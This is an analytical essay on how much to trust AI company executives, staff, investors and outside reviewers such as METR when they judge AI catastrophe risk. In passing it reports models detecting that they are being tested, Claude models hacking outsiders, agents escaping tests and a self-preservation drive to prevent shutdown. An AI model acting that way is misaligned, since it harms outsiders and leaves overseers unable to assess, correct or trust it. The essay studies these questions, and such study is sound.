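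The founders own about 240 million shares each, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and have pledged to give away 80 percent. A 10 percent fall in the price would still cost each of them around $400 million of what they plan to keep, so by the same self-interested reasoning they should oppose the delay. But a billionaire can lose a tenth of a fortune and live exactly as before. An engineer may have a mortgage and nearly all their savings in one company's stock, so the smaller holding could influence the engineer more than the larger one influences a founder.

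These calculations leave out concern for other people, which probably matters more to most employees. They also assume that the share price stays down, but a delay that ends well might cost nothing to anyone who can wait to sell. The result depends heavily on how much the delay reduces the risk. If it cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth only $13,000 to the engineer, who then has a financial reason to believe that lower estimate.

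Experiments show that having a stake in an outcome can change what people sincerely expect. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues paired students as plaintiff and defendant, gave them the same documents from a lawsuit and asked them to predict the judge's award. When students learned their role before reading the documents, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was only about $6,900, which shows that the role had influenced how they read the evidence.

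Something similar may have happened before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong looked up the home purchases of 400 managers who worked with mortgage-backed securities. Managers who secretly expected a crash should have sold their houses or avoided buying bigger ones. But the 400 managers did no better with their own homes than lawyers or analysts in other fields, which suggests that most of them believed in the securities their bonuses depended on.

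The evidence from AI companies is thinner. Owning stock does not stop everyone from speaking out. Hubinger gave his extinction estimate weeks before Anthropic's listing, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million rather than promise not to criticise OpenAI. But both men are safety researchers with unusually strong views, and the public record would not show employees who kept quiet to protect their shares.

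No known study compares the risk estimates of AI company employees who own a lot of company stock with those of employees who own little. A simple comparison could mislead, because the earliest recruits usually have the most valuable stock, and at Anthropic they may also have joined because they were the most worried about AI. Surveying the same people before and after they sold most of their shares would be better. If their risk estimates rose after the sale, with no new evidence about AI, owning the stock had probably lowered them.

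Executives and employees both own stock, so ownership alone is a weaker explanation for a gap in how they see AI risk. If stock makes people complacent, it should affect both groups, and any difference would come from how much of their wealth is in company stock.

### What outside shareholders have asked for

At ordinary listed companies, shareholders can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. The results usually do not bind the board, but strong support for a proposal embarrasses it. In 2024, investors in Alphabet and Meta proposed that the companies report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. The proposals won about 17.6 percent of the vote at Alphabet and 16.7 percent at Meta.

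Those figures understate support among ordinary investors, because founders control most of the votes. Page and Brin have about 51 percent at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent at Meta, so neither proposal could have passed if the founders opposed it. If they did oppose the proposals and everyone voted, roughly 36 percent of the other votes at Alphabet and 43 percent at Meta were in favour.

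No shareholder has a majority at Amazon or Microsoft, so votes there are a better guide to what investors think. In 2024, about 10 percent of the votes at Amazon supported a new board committee to oversee AI. That December, about 36 percent at Microsoft supported a report on where the company gets its training data, the most support for any of the four proposals. None of the four was about extinction or loss of control.

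No shareholder proposal on AI risk is known to have passed at any of these four companies in 2025 or 2026. For the 2026 season, the US securities regulator stopped reviewing most companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot, which made it easier for companies to exclude them without its approval. A low number of votes on AI proposals in 2026 would therefore not show that shareholders had lost interest.

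Investors have asked for more caution mainly when little of their money was at stake. They vote to request reports, and Quartz reported that investors surveyed by Just Capital wanted companies to spend a larger share of their AI budgets on safety than executives planned to. When a great deal of money was at stake in November 2023, OpenAI's investors pressed for the quickest return to business. They may also have thought Altman's return was the safest outcome, but no major investor is known to have publicly supported the directors.

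Anthropic's warnings did not deter buyers either. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a company that has to weigh humanity's interests alongside theirs. Reuters reported an expected value of $1.5 trillion when the filing came out, and Huamani put the company's value at $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading.

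Anthropic's share price is very weak evidence of how likely investors think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 20 percent can't protect their savings by avoiding Anthropic, because extinction would make every other investment worthless too. Their choice of shares affects their wealth only if people survive, so even a frightened investor has a reason to buy.

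## Whose judgement of the risk deserves more weight

When a company's chief executive is calm about AI risk and one of its engineers is alarmed, outsiders have to decide how far to believe each of them. Credentials are little help. Harford (2026) describes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Outsiders do better to ask what each person has seen, what they could learn from it and what they stand to gain from a particular answer.

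### The case for trusting staff

The argument for giving more weight to staff's judgement has three premises: staff see unreleased models before anyone else, seeing a model makes a person a better judge of its danger, and staff have less reason than executives to play the danger down.

Some staff see the models first, but many see only one part of the work. An engineer who keeps the training computers running may never read a record of an agent misbehaving, and a recruiter may learn about an incident from the news. Some outsiders also get access to the models. In February and March 2026, the nonprofit METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

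Staff may still gain a larger advantage over the public. When Field and colleagues interviewed AI researchers in 2025, 20 gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and four expected a public release. The most common reason for expecting companies to keep them was that a company wouldn't want its competitors to have the same help.

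Watching a model improves a person's judgement of its risk only if the model behaves as it normally would. Some models can detect when people are testing them. In a March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that this awareness might weaken the company's assessment of the model's alignment. An engineer who has watched a model behave well in 500 tests has learned little about its normal behaviour if the model detected that 490 of them were tests, yet may still be more confident than someone who has watched none.

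Today's model may also be a poor guide to the next one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. So staff know best what a model has done recently, but like everyone else, they have to guess how likely it is to lead to a catastrophe.

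Staff have less to lose from a delay than a founder with billions of dollars in shares, but many have most of their savings in the same company. Safety staff also have reasons to overestimate the danger. Their work matters less if the risk is small, and someone who has spent ten years on a problem may find it hard to conclude that it was never serious. This can bias even people who are sincere.

### Who joins and who leaves

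Many safety researchers were worried about AI before any company hired them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a company hires 50 safety researchers whose average estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent when they start. If the average is still 20 percent two years later, what they saw inside the company has not, on balance, changed their minds. If it has risen to 30 percent, they may have seen something alarming, though they may also have influenced one another.

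A company could find out by asking new employees to estimate the risk and asking them again every year. No frontier company is known to have published such figures.

People who were worried early may have been right, but they formed their view from public arguments that outsiders can judge for themselves. Staff judgement deserves extra weight where it draws on what they have learned since joining.

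Resignations also distort estimates of how worried safety researchers are. Suppose that of 100 safety researchers, 20 put the risk at 50 percent and 80 put it at 10 percent, for an average of 18 percent. If ten of the more worried group resign, the average among those who remain falls to about 14 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. A reporter who interviews only the ten who left will hear 50 percent, while an executive who surveys the remaining staff will get an average of about 14 percent and might think that people have become less worried.

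People don't always leave because they rate the risk higher than colleagues who stay. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger roughly agreed about the danger, but Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed. Each now has a personal reason to think he chose well. Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly. For example, someone who left OpenAI in 2024 has never worked with the internal models that alarmed staff in 2026.

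### The case for trusting executives

Executives hear from every team and talk to governments and the leaders of rival companies. This matters because the chance of a catastrophe depends on more than the model. In the invented example below, a catastrophe requires all three events, and each probability is the chance of that event if the ones above it have happened.

| Event | Engineer's estimate | Executive's estimate |
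|---|---|---|
| The model has dangerous goals | 40% | 10% |
| The company's safeguards fail | 50% | 50% |
| Governments and other companies fail to contain it | 50% | 20% |
| All three (catastrophe) | 10% | 1% |

The engineer has studied the model and the executive has discussed emergency plans with officials. An outsider who believes each of them on the subject they know best would multiply 40, 50 and 20 percent and get 4 percent. This method is better than choosing between their overall estimates of 10 and 1 percent, or averaging them, because neither person is the better judge of all three events.

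But executives learn what is happening across teams mostly from other people's reports, and bad news can be left out as those reports move up the company. NASA's managers had a wider view of the Space Shuttle than any one engineer, but Richard Feynman found that their estimates of the danger were far too low. Executives learn about governments and rivals more directly, though rivals have reasons to mislead them.

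Executives also have the most to lose from a delay, in money and reputation, and this can affect what their company tells the authorities. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. One concerns a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude models hacked outsiders. Anthropic called these incidents "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from the letter.

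Dario Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better, but said its costly decisions in favour of safety over the past year far outweighed Calvin's list. He cited its strong safeguards against biological weapons and its support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions were very costly to Anthropic. So companies don't always put their commercial interest first, but an executive's reassurance still deserves less weight because of that interest.

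The same interest can make an executive's warning more valuable. Imagine 1,000 companies, of which 100 have a dangerous model. Safety researchers warn the public at 90 of the dangerous companies, but also at 540 of the 900 safe ones, because they worry easily. Executives warn at only 30 of the dangerous companies and 45 of the safe ones. The table shows how likely a company is to be dangerous after an outsider hears from a researcher or an executive, compared with 10 percent beforehand.

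| Speaker | After a warning | After reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | 14% | 3% |
| Executive | 40% | 8% |

The executive's warning raises the estimate much more than the researcher's does, because executives in this example rarely warn without cause. Similarly, reassurance from a worried safety team is stronger evidence than reassurance from the chief executive, because a worried team is less likely to offer it without cause.

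This advantage disappears if warnings help sell the product. If executives also warned at 180 of the safe companies to attract attention, their warnings would raise the estimate to only 14 percent, the same as the researcher's. How much weight Amodei's warnings deserve therefore depends partly on whether they help or hurt Anthropic's business.

### Who has forecast AI progress best

Past forecasts offer a more direct test of judgement. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group that had overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd calculated that someone who expected what the leaders promised in six months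 to take six to 18 months would have predicted progress pretty well.

Almost everyone underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he expected AI to score only 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It reached 94 percent by September. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics.

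The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) is harsher on company leaders than Todd is. By August 2026 it had marked four of its five settled forecasts as missed, including predictions for 2025 by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The two verdicts are compatible, because a forecast that comes true nine months late misses a strict deadline but is a good guess by Todd's standard. The site also selects the most prominent predictions, which are more likely to be extreme.

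Todd's result supports giving leaders' views on the speed of AI more weight than many critics do, but it is a narrower test than it looks. Most of the forecasts depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. It did, so everyone who expected fast progress did well on many questions at once. Even a chief executive who says every year that a breakthrough is close will look right when progress is fast. Predicting fast progress also helps to raise money, so leaders may have predicted it partly for that reason and happened to be nearly right.

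Todd compared leaders with outside experts and forecasters. No known study has scored the companies' own staff in the same way, but one former employee's record gives a hint. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable items had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure later raised to about 75 percent. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Like the company leaders, Kokotajlo therefore expected slightly too much progress, although he had far less to gain from doing so.

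### Why a good forecaster of progress may misjudge catastrophe

Predicting what AI can do is different from predicting what it will do to the world. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now, but they were badly wrong about its mathematical ability. The risk of a catastrophe also depends on how companies, governments and criminals use AI, which is hard to predict from test scores.

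People who forecast AI progress can extend a trend and correct themselves when the next result comes out. Todd, for example, underestimated the trend in early 2025, noticed, and became more accurate by the end of the year. People who forecast catastrophe have no such trend to extend and get hardly any feedback.

A year without an AI catastrophe provides little evidence about whose estimate of the risk is better. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent a year and an executive puts it at 1 percent. The engineer then gives a safe year a probability of 90 percent and the executive gives it 99 percent, so a safe year favours the executive's estimate by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. It would take about 24 safe years to favour it by 10 to 1. A single new benchmark result can provide that much evidence about which of two forecasts of AI progress is better.

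A person can also have different incentives when predicting AI progress than when judging AI risk. A company leader benefits from saying that AI will soon be powerful but usually loses from saying that it will soon be deadly, so the same leader may be slightly too optimistic about progress and much too optimistic about safety. Still, someone who is badly wrong about the speed of progress will probably be wrong about the risk too.

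Forecasts of smaller events would make a better test, because they would test judgement of danger rather than of progress. Before each new model, a company could ask staff and executives how likely it is that an agent will escape from a test within six months, or that the monitors will miss a serious violation. After a few dozen such questions, it would know which group was more accurate about its own safety. That would still be little evidence of which group is more accurate about extinction.

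### Do people who know more worry more?

One reason to trust safety staff is that they have studied the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to see how their knowledge of AI safety related to their views. About two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. About a tenth of the people Field contacted responded.

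Their opinions formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AI systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. They expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge on their own and wanted more caution.

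Even so, 77 percent of all participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate them. Some must have agreed with both, which is consistent, since a person can take a risk seriously and still think others exaggerate it.

Many participants did not know basic ideas of AI safety, such as *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their final goal. An AI system built to cure a disease and one built to make money would both do better if nobody switched them off, so both have a reason to prevent a shutdown. Only 21 percent of participants knew the term well or fairly well. Field's summary gives this as the share who "had heard of" it, which is too low, because the 63 percent whom Field counts as unfamiliar include people who had heard the term but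 knew nothing more.

Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in this knowledge account for only about 5 percent of the variation in their answers.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, a safety researcher's concern deserves more weight than a sceptic's lack of concern. But, as in the larger 2023 survey, people may have been worried before they read the research, and those who join a safety group probably learn its vocabulary and adopt its opinions at the same time.

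The safety researchers alone could also produce much of the correlation. Suppose that 20 of 100 other experts know the term, and that half of those 20 and half of the remaining 80 think the risk is overstated. Among these 100, knowing the term is unrelated to concern. If we add ten safety researchers who all know the term and take the risk seriously, the share who call the risk overstated falls to a third among people who know the term (10 of 30) and stays at half among the rest. Field's survey had at most about ten safety researchers, and most of them came from one fellowship programme.

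Field ran an experiment that could help separate cause from effect. Participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. This is slight evidence against the idea that people are calm only because they haven't heard the arguments. But a five-minute text is a weak substitute for years of study, and only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the last part of the survey.

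Even if knowledge did cause concern, the concern could still be inaccurate. The most worried participants knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same data to argue that people worry because they don't understand how current systems work.

### An outside check on one company's judgement

The nonprofit METR's reviews of Anthropic show how outsiders see a company's judgement, but they don't compare executives with staff, because a company's official assessment draws on both. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees to conclude that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence did not adequately support that conclusion.

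Anthropic's August report covered more capable models. The company argued, among other things, that they were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had missed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

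Because capabilities are growing, it matters why someone calls a risk low. Suppose Anthropic puts the chance that a model is misaligned at 1 percent, and a reviewer puts it at 20 percent. If a misaligned model has only a 1 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 0.01 percent by Anthropic's estimate and 0.2 percent by the reviewer's, and both can call it low. If that 1 percent chance rises to 50 percent for the next model, the risk becomes 0.5 percent by Anthropic's estimate and 10 percent by the reviewer's. Anthropic and the reviewer will then disagree sharply, although they seemed to agree about the first model.

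Jurkovic and colleagues saw Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports one part of the case for trusting insiders, since people who read only what a company publishes may be too reassured. However, they described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on that report.

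METR had much more access for two studies it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. From the other study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to combine it. Executives and staff could therefore have all the same information and still reasonably disagree.

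METR is not a fully independent judge. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a company could not audit it, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review.

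METR published serious criticism despite these ties, and Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic removed nothing from the October review and that they changed none of their conclusions. But METR reviewed Anthropic repeatedly in 2026, and the company could have refused to invite it back. METR's criticism is therefore easier to trust than its reassurance, just as an executive's warning can deserve more weight than an executive's reassurance.
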